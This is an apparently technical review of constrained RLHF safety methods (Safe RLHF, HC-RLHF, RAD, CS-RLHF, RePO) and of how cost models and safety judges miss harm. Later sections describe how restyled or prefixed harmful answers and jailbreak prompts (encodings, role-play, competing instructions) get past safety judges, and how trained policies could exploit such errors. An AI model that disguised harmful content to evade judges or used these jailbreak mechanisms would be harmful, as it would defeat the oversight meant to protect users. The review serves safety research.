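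Many later methods also limit the average cost rather than the cost of each answer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason, that neural networks can't easily keep the cost of every possible answer below zero. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also limits the average, and measures cost with a published cost model from the Beaver project.

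Suppose a policy gives 100 answers. Of these, 95 are safe and cost −1 each, and 5 are harmful and cost 10 each. The average cost is

$$\frac{95 \times (-1) + 5 \times 10}{100} = -0.45$$

so the policy meets a limit of zero. The cost model is not in any doubt about the five harmful answers. In Dai and colleagues' interpretation, $\sigma(C)$ is the predicted chance that people would find an answer more harmful than one exactly on the border, and for a cost of 10 that chance is 99.995%.

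More generally, let safe answers cost $-a$ and harmful ones $b$, and let the average have to be $-d$ or lower. The limit then allows a share $p$ of harmful answers up to

$$p = \frac{a - d}{a + b}$$

With the numbers above and $d = 0$, this is 1/11, or about 9.1%. A policy can therefore meet the limit in two ways, by giving fewer harmful answers or by lowering the cost of its safe ones, perhaps with firmer refusals. If the cost of safe answers falls to −5, the allowed share rises to 13.3%, even under the stricter limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their last two rounds. So $d$, which they describe as a way to control the probability of harmful answers, does so only indirectly.

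Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting *safety compensation*. They tested it on a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although the cost model flagged nearly half of its answers as unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer.

That starting point was chosen to expose the problem, and a run of Safe RLHF does not necessarily end there. People judged 2.45% of Beaver-v3's answers harmful, which includes both harm that the average limit permits and harm that the learned harm model misses.

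### Why the multiplier falls

The multiplier $\lambda$ depends only on the average cost, so it falls in the example despite the five harmful answers. With the step size of 0.04 from the later rounds, an average of −0.45 lowers $\lambda$ by about 1.8% per update when $\lambda$ is 1. If the average stayed there, $\lambda$ would fall from 1 to 0.5 after about 55 updates, and reward's share of the total weight would rise from half to two thirds.

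In the example, a harmful answer's cost is 11 points higher than a safe one's. At $\lambda = 1$, training favours the harmful answer only if its reward is more than 11 points higher. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward must be more than 5.5 points higher, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ more than 1.1. As the multiplier falls, training favours harmful answers in more cases, and the average cost rises back towards the limit.

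*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that if this process reaches the exact optimum and the best $\lambda$ is above zero, the average cost equals the limit. The best $\lambda$ is zero only if the policy that ignores cost already meets the limit. So whenever the limit constrains the policy, the optimal policy produces as much harm on average as the limit allows. Because the combined score is $R - \lambda C$, the harmful answers it produces are the ones that gain the most reward for their cost.

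Dai and colleagues wanted the multiplier to behave this way. By the third round, they considered their model safe enough that training should maintain its harmlessness rather than increase it. Constant pressure to lower cost could have made the model refuse too much. But a policy's average cost can be below the limit because all its answers are safe or because very safe answers offset a few dangerous ones, and the average doesn't show which.

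### The comparison with fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights in place of the multiplier: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights made the model more helpful at the expense of harmlessness. This is unsurprising, since at a weight of 0.01 an answer with a cost of 10 loses only a tenth of a point of reward. Weights of 5 and above made the model more harmless at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

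It's not obvious why changing the weight during training should work better than fixing it. For a fixed $\lambda$, the optimal policy has a known form, and the best policy under an average limit is the one for the best $\lambda$. A developer who knew that value in advance could use it from the start and, with an equally strong KL penalty, reach the same optimum. Either none of the seven weights was close to the best value, or changing the weight helps while the policy is still far from the optimum.

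The choice of judge may matter too. In the Lagrangian Reward Augmentation experiments, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N answers hardly changed as the weight on cost rose from 0 to 0.6 to 2, but scores from the Beaver reward and cost models changed clearly. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scores. A judge that partly conflates helpfulness and harmlessness is poorly suited to comparing ways of trading one for the other.

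### More confidence about the same average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness of Safe RLHF, which is that a policy can meet the limit on its training samples by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a safety margin during training:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\, \hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau, \qquad K(\delta) = \frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2\,t_n}{\sqrt{n}}$$

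Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ are the sample mean and standard deviation, $\tau$ is the limit, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. $B$ is the training batch size, and $n$ is the number of prompts set aside for a final test. $t_B$ and $t_n$ are quantiles of Student's t distribution, both about 1.3 at $\delta = 0.1$.

The final test uses the prompts set aside and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + t_n \hat{\mathbb{S}}[C]/\sqrt{n}$. The procedure returns the model if the bound is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit is at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as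 the test prompts. They acknowledge that the second assumption fails if users rephrase requests to avoid detection.

In a test of the guarantee at $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, 30 times and never returned a model over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. In single training runs of Llama3.2-3B at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times.

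The guarantee does little to stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. In the example with 95 safe and 5 harmful answers, the costs have a standard deviation of 2.4. If a policy had these proportions over 4,000 test answers, the upper bound at $\delta = 0.1$ would be about −0.40, and the policy would pass. The test only ensures that the average cost is low, which it is here, so it lowers the largest allowed share of harmful answers only from 9.1% to about 8.5%.

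The margin used in training is a stronger deterrent than the one in the final test, because $K(\delta)$ is much larger than the final test's factor. In the example, with batches of 100, the left side of the constraint would be about 0.9, well over a limit of zero. This may be why Chittepu and colleagues found fewer answers above the harm threshold with HC-RLHF than with Safe RLHF. But they trained the cost model only on rankings, without safe-or-unsafe labels, so a cost of zero may not be the border between safe and harmful answers in these experiments.

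### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

A more direct remedy is to constrain the high costs themselves. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, start from *first-order stochastic dominance*. Sort the costs of a policy's answers from lowest to highest, and let $Q(q)$ be the cost at position $q$ in this order, so that $Q(0.9)$ is higher than 90% of the costs. The trained policy has the safer distribution if its cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any position. Their method, called RAD, replaces this strict condition with one that is easier to train on:

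$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+ \, dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

The plus sign means that a negative gap counts as zero. The weights $w(q)$ determine which part of the distribution matters most, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement.

This relaxed condition does not guarantee dominance, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose every answer of the reference policy has a cost of 0, and after training 95% of answers have a cost of −11 and 5% have a cost of 10. The left side counts positive gaps in full and ignores negative ones, so with equal weights it is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45. This satisfies the condition with the $\kappa = 10$ used in the experiments, even though the worst answers have become worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that the negative gaps usually shrink towards zero as training converges.

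Weighting the highest costs more heavily closes much of this loophole. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the left side in this example is only 5.5, so the policy fails. This also works with an absolute limit. In the earlier example, where safe answers cost −1 and harmful ones 10, the worst tenth has an average cost of 4.5. Requiring that average to be at most zero would cut the allowed share of harmful answers from 9.1% to 0.9%.

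The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs for each of seven weightings. Safe RLHF, the comparison method, used an average limit of −10. The cost model accepted 55% of answers before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF. For HarmBench, whose prompts were not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful.

| RAD weighting | Answers accepted by the cost model | HarmBench, compared with Safe RLHF: less harmful / tie / more harmful |
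|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| One high quantile only | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| Worst fraction (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| Wang distortion | 96% | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |

The CVaR model had a higher average learned cost than Safe RLHF, so it was the worse model by Safe RLHF's criterion. Yet its worst answers had lower costs, and the cost model flagged 3% of its answers, compared with 7% of Safe RLHF's. The CVaR model's answers scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF's, but answers from the models trained with the power and exponential weightings did not.

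The HarmBench results are weaker. The power and exponential weightings led by 8 to 10 percentage points, with about half of the comparisons tied. CVaR led by less than 4 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs. Equal weights gave no advantage, so any benefit probably comes from the emphasis on high costs. As with HC-RLHF, the cost model learned only from rankings, so the acceptance rates depend on a zero point that training did not fix.

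### A penalty on the average, and a penalty on each answer

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the moving multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C] - \tau\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. The penalty applies only when the average cost is over the limit. Their cost model is also different, a classifier that gives scores from 0 to 1.

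The paper's theorem has two parts. The optimal policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the average limit, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof of the second part assumes that rewards are never negative. If the excess were larger than $\varepsilon$, the penalty would be larger than $R_{\max}$ and the policy's total score would be negative, so a policy within the limit would score higher. If rewards can go as low as $-R_{\max}$, as the theorem's wording allows, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.

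The theorem gives a useful bound only when penalties are large. With rewards of up to 10, $\lambda = 30$ guarantees only that the average cost is at most 0.33 over the limit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

More importantly, the theorem applies only to the average. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", because they think a limit on the worst possible answer would make training brittle. The policy with 95 safe and 5 harmful answers has an average below zero, so a limit of zero would not penalize it. Safe RLHF would still penalize the five harmful answers, by a shrinking amount, until $\lambda$ reached zero.

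In practice CS-RLHF did better than its theorem guarantees. With $\lambda = 30$, every test answer scored as safe, including answers to prompts written to defeat the model's safeguards, although many became much less helpful. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many answers to those prompts still scored as unsafe. Human judges preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness on 677 of 1,172 prompts and Safe RLHF on 455. The two systems differed in both their cost models and their penalties, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

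Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, makes a small change to the formula with a large effect. It takes the positive part of each answer's cost *before* averaging:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda > 0}\ \Big[-J_R(\theta) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C(x,y))\big]\Big]$$

A safe answer now contributes zero however low its cost, so it can't offset a harmful one. In the running example the new average is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and it reaches zero only when no answer has a positive cost. Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the original one, which limits the cost of every answer. The equivalence depends on letting $\lambda$ grow without bound, but a real run stops at a finite $\lambda$, where a large enough reward can still outweigh an answer's penalty.

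During training, RePO splits each batch by learned cost. It trains on reward alone for answers with a cost at or below zero, and on reward and cost together for the rest. Peng and colleagues applied it to Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. In the test that started with nearly half of the answers flagged, RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers in each batch, while training under the average limit did not. This is good evidence that the form of the constraint matters, since both methods used the same kind of learned cost. However, Peng and colleagues counted the unsafe answers with the same cost model they used in training.

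Pandit and colleagues apply a similar per-answer penalty after training, when their system picks the best of several sampled answers. The system scores each answer by $R - \lambda \max(0, C - \tau)$, where $R$ is the answer's reward, $C$ is its cost and $\tau$ is the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen answer's cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$.

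### Missed harm passes every one of these limits

Now suppose the cost model wrongly gives the five harmful answers a cost of −1, the same as the safe ones. The average cost and the average of the worst tenth are then both −1, and the standard deviation and the average positive part are both 0. The policy would satisfy a limit of zero on any of these measures, and HC-RLHF's final test would approve it with the same confidence as it would a policy that gave no harmful answers.

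The theorems don't rule this out, because they define safety as a property of the learned cost. "Certifiable" and "high-confidence" describe how reliably a policy meets a limit on that cost, even if the cost fails to identify some harm. When human experts reviewed 898 CS-RLHF answers that the system's cost model had accepted, they judged 56 of them unsafe.

Penalising only positive costs can make missed harm more common. For example, a missed harmful answer might have a cost of −1 and a safe answer a cost of −3, with the harmful answer's reward higher by 2. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the cost difference cancels the reward difference in the formula for the optimal policy, so training leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged. RePO treats both costs as zero, so the odds of the harmful answer over the safe one rise by a factor of 54.6. This result is calculated from the formulas,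 not measured in an experiment. A developer who adopts RePO to remove tolerated harm therefore depends more on the cost model's signs being correct.

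## Harmful answers worded to look harmless

A harm model can misjudge whether an answer is harmful because of how the answer is worded. During training, the model learns to use any feature of the text that predicts people's judgements of harm. Violent words and a hostile tone often accompany harm, while warnings and refusals often accompany harmless answers. A model that relies on these cues can do well on ordinary test data and still flag a harmless answer that contains alarming words, or miss a harmful answer that sounds calm and responsible.

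The harm penalty itself can make this kind of missed harm more common, because it shifts probability from harmful answers that the harm model flags to equally helpful ones that it accepts. If responsible-sounding wording lowers an answer's harm score, a policy may learn to give the same harmful instructions in that wording. Experiments are needed to measure how much wording changes the scores of real harm models.

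### False alarms on sensitive words

Pandit and colleagues argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords instead of meaning. They trained a replacement cost model for CS-RLHF, their system with a fixed penalty, on 2,500 prompt-and-answer pairs labeled safe or unsafe. The pairs included harmless answers with sensitive terms, such as educational material on ethical hacking, so that the terms alone would not predict the label.

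The paper's two main examples are both false alarms. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer recommends calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model gives this answer 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 and marks it unsafe, while the new model gives it 0.05. In the other, the answer refuses to explain how to get sensitive information out of government databases. The Safe RLHF model gives it 0.70, and the new model gives it 0.35.

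Further examples come from XSTest, a public benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 prompts that are dangerous. The Safe RLHF model flagged a list of ways to kill time at an airport. It also gave a score of 0.985 to a refusal to suggest a place for a murder, higher than the 0.839 it gave to the only harmful answer in the paper's tables that both models scored.

These examples don't isolate the effect of the answer's words. The cost model scores the question and the answer together, and most of the alarming words are in the questions. The refusal about murder may have scored high because of what the user asked.

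Pandit and colleagues also compared the two models on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, after training their own model on the matching training data. The Safe RLHF model flagged 422 of the 466 harmless answers and all 534 harmful ones. Their model flagged 22 of the harmless answers and all but 8 of the harmful ones.

The old model labelled only 57.8% of these answers correctly, whereas its developers, Dai and colleagues, reported at least 84.5% for each of their three cost models. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, different input formats or different cut-offs. Until someone explains the gap, we don't know how severe the false-alarm problem was in Safe RLHF itself.

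### Does the new cost model find more harm?

Pandit and colleagues claim that CS-RLHF is about eight times "more efficient" than Safe RLHF at identifying unsafe responses. The claim rests on a test with 1,000 prompts from their own dataset. The Safe RLHF policy and the CS-RLHF policy each answered every prompt, and both cost models scored all the answers. The paper then gives human experts' verdicts on the answers that each model accepted:

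| Policy that gave the answers | Cost model | Answers accepted | Unsafe, according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The factor of eight appears to be the ratio of 786 to 94, both counts of *accepted* answers. Accepting more answers is mostly an improvement, since over 90% of the answers the new model accepted were harmless. The new model raised fewer false alarms, but it did not find more harm. On the Safe RLHF policy's answers, it missed 72 harmful ones, while the old model missed 8. The share of accepted answers that were harmful was about the same for both models.

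The paper's figure of roughly 92% agreement with human judgement seems to come from the same table. Of the answers that the new model accepted across both policies, experts judged 92.4% safe, compared with 93.5% for the old model. Neither number measures the share of harmful answers a model catches, because that would require expert verdicts on the flagged answers too.

On XSTest, the new model's judgments matched people's much better than the old model's did. Human judges counted 221 correct responses among the Safe RLHF policy's answers to the 250 harmless prompts, while the new model counted 225 and the old model 18. On the 200 dangerous prompts, the judges counted 179 correct refusals, the new model 187 and the old model 14. So at least eight of the answers that the new model counted as correct refusals were not correct refusals according to the judges.

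Pandit and colleagues also claim that the Safe RLHF model can accept harmful answers that avoid the words it has learned to flag. The tables they cite contain only harmless answers. A longer table includes one harmful answer, about getting information past surveillance in a dystopian story, and both models flagged it. Experts found 8 unsafe answers among the 94 that the Safe RLHF model accepted, so it does miss some harm, but those counts don't show whether wording was the cause.

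One answer from the Safe RLHF policy fits the suspected pattern. In reply to a question about money laundering, it condemns the practice, describes a method, and then recommends seeing a legal and financial adviser. Pandit and colleagues label the answer unsafe but don't report its learned cost, so the cost model may have missed the harm, or the training objective may have tolerated it. For two harmful answers from their own CS-RLHF policy, they report cost model scores of 0.92 and 0.89, so the model detected the harm but training failed to remove it.

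Replacing the cost model made the trained policy safer. Pandit and colleagues tested all four combinations of cost model and penalty on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Human judges considered 57.0% of answers safe with both parts from Safe RLHF, 71.0% with only the cost model replaced, 67.5% with only the penalty replaced, and 91.5% with both replaced. WildGuard, an independent guard model, gave similar results. Pandit and colleagues list a fuller separation of the two changes as future work.

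The policy's improvement doesn't prove that the new cost model detects more harm. If the old model flagged most refusals, the policy may have improved simply because training stopped penalising them. The new model's scores also range from 0 to 1, while Safe RLHF's original costs are unbounded, so the same multiplier has a different effect on each.

### Can rankings overwhelm the safety labels?

Pandit and colleagues blame the false alarms on the rankings in the Safe RLHF cost model's training data. When annotators compare two safe answers, they still have to rank one as more harmful, which pushes that answer's cost up. They argue that with enough such comparisons, this effect outweighs the safety label and the cost becomes positive.

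The paper's example fixes the cost of a very safe answer at −0.9. A second safe answer has a cost of $C_2$, and annotators always rank it as slightly more harmful than the first. If $N$ comparisons push $C_2$ up and $K$ labels push it down, the relevant part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(C_2) = -N \log \sigma(C_2 + 0.9) - K \log \sigma(-C_2)$$

The loss is lowest where the two pressures balance:

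$$K\,\sigma(C_2) = N\,\big[1 - \sigma(C_2 + 0.9)\big]$$

This makes $C_2$ positive whenever $N/K$ exceeds about 1.73. Pandit and colleagues use $K = 5$ answers, which form $N = K(K-1)/2 = 10$ pairs, so $N/K$ is 2. The best value of $C_2$ is then about 0.12, so the safe answer counts as harmful. With more answers, $N/K$ grows and the problem gets worse.

The example assumes that the loss counts each label once per answer but each comparison once per pair. The loss that Dai and colleagues published attaches a sign term to *both* answers in *every* pair. An answer that appears in ten comparisons therefore has its label counted ten times. $N/K$ is always 1, and the balance condition becomes

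$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(-C_2 - 0.9) \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_2 = -0.45$$

The second answer ends up halfway between the first answer's cost and zero, on the safe side, however many comparisons there are. (The example also treats all ten pairs as comparisons between the same two answers, although five answers contain only one such pair.)

The result doesn't depend on the value −0.9. If a safe answer's cost is zero or higher, its label pushes the cost down with a strength of $\sigma(C_2)$, which is at least one half. A comparison with a lower-cost answer pushes it up with a strength of less than one half, so the net push is downward. The same reasoning applies to missed harm. Comparisons with a worse answer push a harmful answer's cost down but can't push it below zero by themselves.

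This calculation lets every score move independently. A real cost model computes all its scores with the same parameters, and annotators' labels and rankings sometimes contradict each other, so safe answers may still get positive costs. But a growing number of comparisons is not enough to explain those positive costs.

A second example in the paper has a simpler problem, which is that it treats the safe answer as the "winner", whereas in Dai and colleagues' harm data the winner is the more harmful answer. Both answers are correctly scored, the safe one with a cost of −0.92 and the unsafe one with a cost of 2.61, but the example reports a surprisingly large Safe RLHF loss of 12.2. With the answers the right way round, the loss is about 0.44.

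### Restyling the same harmful answer

A better test of wording keeps the harm fixed and changes the style. Several studies have done this with *safety judges*, which are harm models that grade finished answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, a news report and a story. People who had not seen the original labels then labelled the new versions, and agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time. The table gives each judge's miss rate, the share of harmful answers that it accepted:

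| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The story style made three of the four judges miss more harm, though nobody designed it to fool them. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more harm, but it flagged more harmless stories. There were only 50 harmful answers, so each one accounts for two percentage points, and WildGuard's increase comes from five answers. A rewrite may also remove some harmful detail without changing the human label, in which case some of the judges' more lenient verdicts would be reasonable.

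Wachi and colleagues' best-of-N experiment relied on the HarmBench classifier's labels, so the classifier's weakness affects it too. If some harmful answers took the form of stories, the experiment may have undercounted the harmful answers that the learned harm model missed.

Eiras and colleagues then tried changes designed to make the judges miss harmful answers, such as adding harmless material around them. One change made WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, classify every harmful answer as harmless. The same change did not affect the miss rate of the HarmBench classifier, which had risen the most with the story style. So a judge that works well on one kind of rewording may fail completely on another.

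Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added a fixed sentence or two before or after the harmful text and left the text itself unchanged, so no detail was lost. They tested eight judges, one of them a simple keyword matcher, on 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench data. For each judge, they counted how often an addition turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. They also had most of the judges grade the same unchanged answers three times, because a judge can contradict itself even when the text stays the same.

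Most judges' verdicts rarely changed when text was added to make a harmful answer look harmless. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model used with a general grading prompt, was an exception. Putting a brief refusal before the harmful text changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while its verdicts were inconsistent on only 0.5% of the unchanged answers. The same addition changed 0.4% of the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Llama Guard 4 was vulnerable to a claim of educational purpose, which changed 12.3% of its verdicts. No addition changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's open guard model, which is within its normal inconsistency.

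These two additions make new claims about the answer or its purpose, so they arguably change more than style. Zhou and colleagues therefore report tone-only additions, such as disclaimers and moral reflection, separately. The tone-only additions changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Both rates are several times the judges' normal inconsistency, but the individual effects did not pass the study's strictest statistical test.

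Warnings sometimes made judges more lenient, but a moralising ending made Llama Guard 4 stricter. It flagged 16 harmful answers that it had previously accepted and accepted none that it had previously flagged. The effect of a cue depends on what the judge has learned and on the kind of harm. The two largest effects were concentrated in prose, including disinformation, and included no changed verdicts on malware or hacking.

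In training, how consistent the errors are may matter as much as how often they occur. When Zhou and colleagues graded the altered answers three times, the educational claim caused Llama Guard 4 to miss the harm all three times in 11.9% of the harmful answers. Random errors would partly average out over many training samples, but a policy can learn to exploit an error that occurs every time. Neither study trained a policy against its judges or tested the Safe RLHF cost model, so we don't know how often policies learn to exploit such errors in practice.

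Better grading instructions can help. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter grading prompt that focused only on harmful content, the effect of the opening refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had already included an instruction to ignore tone. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that 13 judges mostly applied their own standard of safety even when instructed to apply a different policy. The Safe RLHF cost model doesn't take grading instructions, so its developers would have to correct it with new training data.

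### Harm without an alarming word

Some harmful answers look harmless without being disguised, because the harm comes from what they leave out. For example, an answer might calmly recommend waiting when a person describes symptoms that need urgent care. A reader needs medical knowledge to notice the problem. The labelling rules for CS-RLHF define unsafe answers as those that "provide, encourage, or implicitly support" harmful actions, but annotators might not apply this definition to missing advice.

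Puri and Prakash (2026) built a dataset of this kind of harm in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. It pairs sound and harmful advice in eight areas, including medicine, finance and law. The instructions for generating the data called for harm by omission in half of the items and harmful recommendations in the other half. The two answers in a pair have similar lengths and amounts of hedging, so neither feature shows which one is harmful.

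In a medical example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. Both answers correctly identify the likely cause. The sound answer says a doctor must see the child that day to rule out something more serious, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. In a financial example, the harmful answer recommends giving up an employer's pension contributions to pay off a credit card faster, and supports this with a confidently stated comparison that is wrong by roughly a factor of ten.

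Puri and Prakash tested two general-purpose reward models from the Skywork family, and before any modification, neither preferred the harmful answer in any of the 799 test pairs. The models preferred harmful answers only after they were deliberately trained on 1,000 pairs with reversed labels, so the study does not show that reward models naturally miss such harm. After this training, the Llama-based model preferred harmful advice in 88% to 98% of the test pairs, depending on the training topic, but its overall score on a standard reward-model benchmark fell by only about five points. Such a benchmark could therefore fail to reveal a badly corrupted reward model.

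The perfect initial result is encouraging, particularly because the Llama-based model is the one that reduced missed harm in Wachi and colleagues' experiment. But the reward models compared two answers to the same question, while a cost model has to decide whether a single answer is harmful without a sound alternative to show what is missing. The reward models also separated the pairs by very wide margins, which suggests that these harmful answers were easier to spot than subtle bad advice would be.

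The study's control experiment is more relevant to accidental errors. Puri and Prakash trained the Llama-based model on 1,000 medical pairs in which *both* answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as better. Afterwards it preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22% of the medical ones, up from zero. They suggest this may be because the polite answers tended to be less specific and the harmful answers in the test tended to be more reassuring. The effect almost disappeared on a separate set of open-ended questions. Still, the experiment suggests that a reward model can start to favor some harmful advice because it has learned to prefer a certain manner, even when every answer in its new training data is safe.

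Scoring helpfulness and harm separately may offer little protection here. Annotators can see that instructions for making drugs are both useful to the user and dangerous. An annotator who notices an error in medical advice will probably mark the answer down on both scales, but one who misses it may rate a clear, reassuring answer as both helpful and harmless. The reward model and the cost model would then learn the same mistake.

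## Adversarial and unfamiliar prompts

The restyling experiments changed the answer but kept the prompt the same. Attackers can't edit a model's answer, but they can write any prompt, including kinds that never appeared in training. Such a prompt may cause the policy to give a harmful answer, and it may also cause the harm model to misjudge that answer.

### The limit covers only the training prompts

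Safe RLHF limits the average cost only over the prompts that the developer uses in the reinforcement learning phase. A prompt outside that set has no effect on the average cost or on the multiplier, however harmful the policy's answer would be, and a rare prompt within the set has very little effect. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of the training prompts, the policy always answers it with a cost of 10, and all other answers have a cost of −1. The average cost is then −0.989, well under a limit of zero, but a user who sends only that kind of prompt gets a harmful answer every time.

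A penalty on each answer, as in RePO, would register this harm, but only because the prompt occurs in training.

The developer also chooses the mix of prompts. At the start of each round, Dai and colleagues adjusted the proportions of four kinds: prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts that the model already handled well, safety prompts that it didn't, and (from the second round) red-teaming prompts. Answers to innocuous requests should have low costs, so adding more of these requests lowers the average cost without making any answer safer.

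The evaluation prompts came from sources similar to those of the training prompts. Some covered the 14 harm categories, some came from public datasets not used in training, and some were a held-out tenth of the red-team prompts. Beaver-v3's harm rate of 2.45% was therefore measured on new prompts of mostly familiar kinds.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes the two causes usually given for why unfamiliar prompts work. In *competing objectives*, a prompt makes safe behaviour conflict with the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. For example, a prompt might combine a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that a refusal would break. In *mismatched generalisation*, a prompt falls within the model's general abilities but outside its safety training. For example, a model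 may have learned to read an unusual text encoding from its enormous pretraining data without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the unmodified requests. Adding instructions that discouraged refusal raised this to 25%, while inverting those instructions lowered it to zero. This comparison is good evidence for competing objectives because it shows that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text.

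The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. When the requests were written in an encoding, the more capable GPT-4 was less safe than GPT-3.5 Turbo, complying with 34% of them compared with 3%. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, 91% were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the request.

For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks still worked on it. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format.

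These models date from 2023, and developers have since trained against many of the same methods, but the general pattern has persisted. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) rewrote 50 harmful requests in six styles and tested them on 36 language models, and every style raised the rate of successful attacks. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) found that many frontier models handle direct harmful requests well but are much less reliable when the same requests take an unfamiliar literary or rhetorical form.

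The explanation is less certain than the pattern. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they tested, so they could confirm the explanation only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a "prominent hypothesis".

### What can fail in a two-score system

Wei and colleagues wrote about the policy. In a system with two scores, competing objectives can produce harm that the harm model sees perfectly well. Leaving out the KL penalty, training favours a harmful answer $h$ over a refusal $r$ when

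$$R(x,h) - R(x,r) > \lambda\,\big[C(x,h) - C(x,r)\big]$$

Suppose the cost gap is 4 and $\lambda = 1$. With an ordinary reward gap of 2, the refusal wins. Suppose the prompt also contains format and tone instructions that a refusal ignores, which lowers the refusal's reward by 3. The reward gap becomes 5 and the harmful answer wins, even though the cost model scored both answers correctly. Training can't raise $\lambda$ for this prompt alone, because the same $\lambda$ applies to all prompts.

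In all three rounds of Safe RLHF training, Dai and colleagues also added a supervised term that kept the policy close to the Alpaca instruction-following data.

Mismatched generalisation can affect the policy, the harm model or both:

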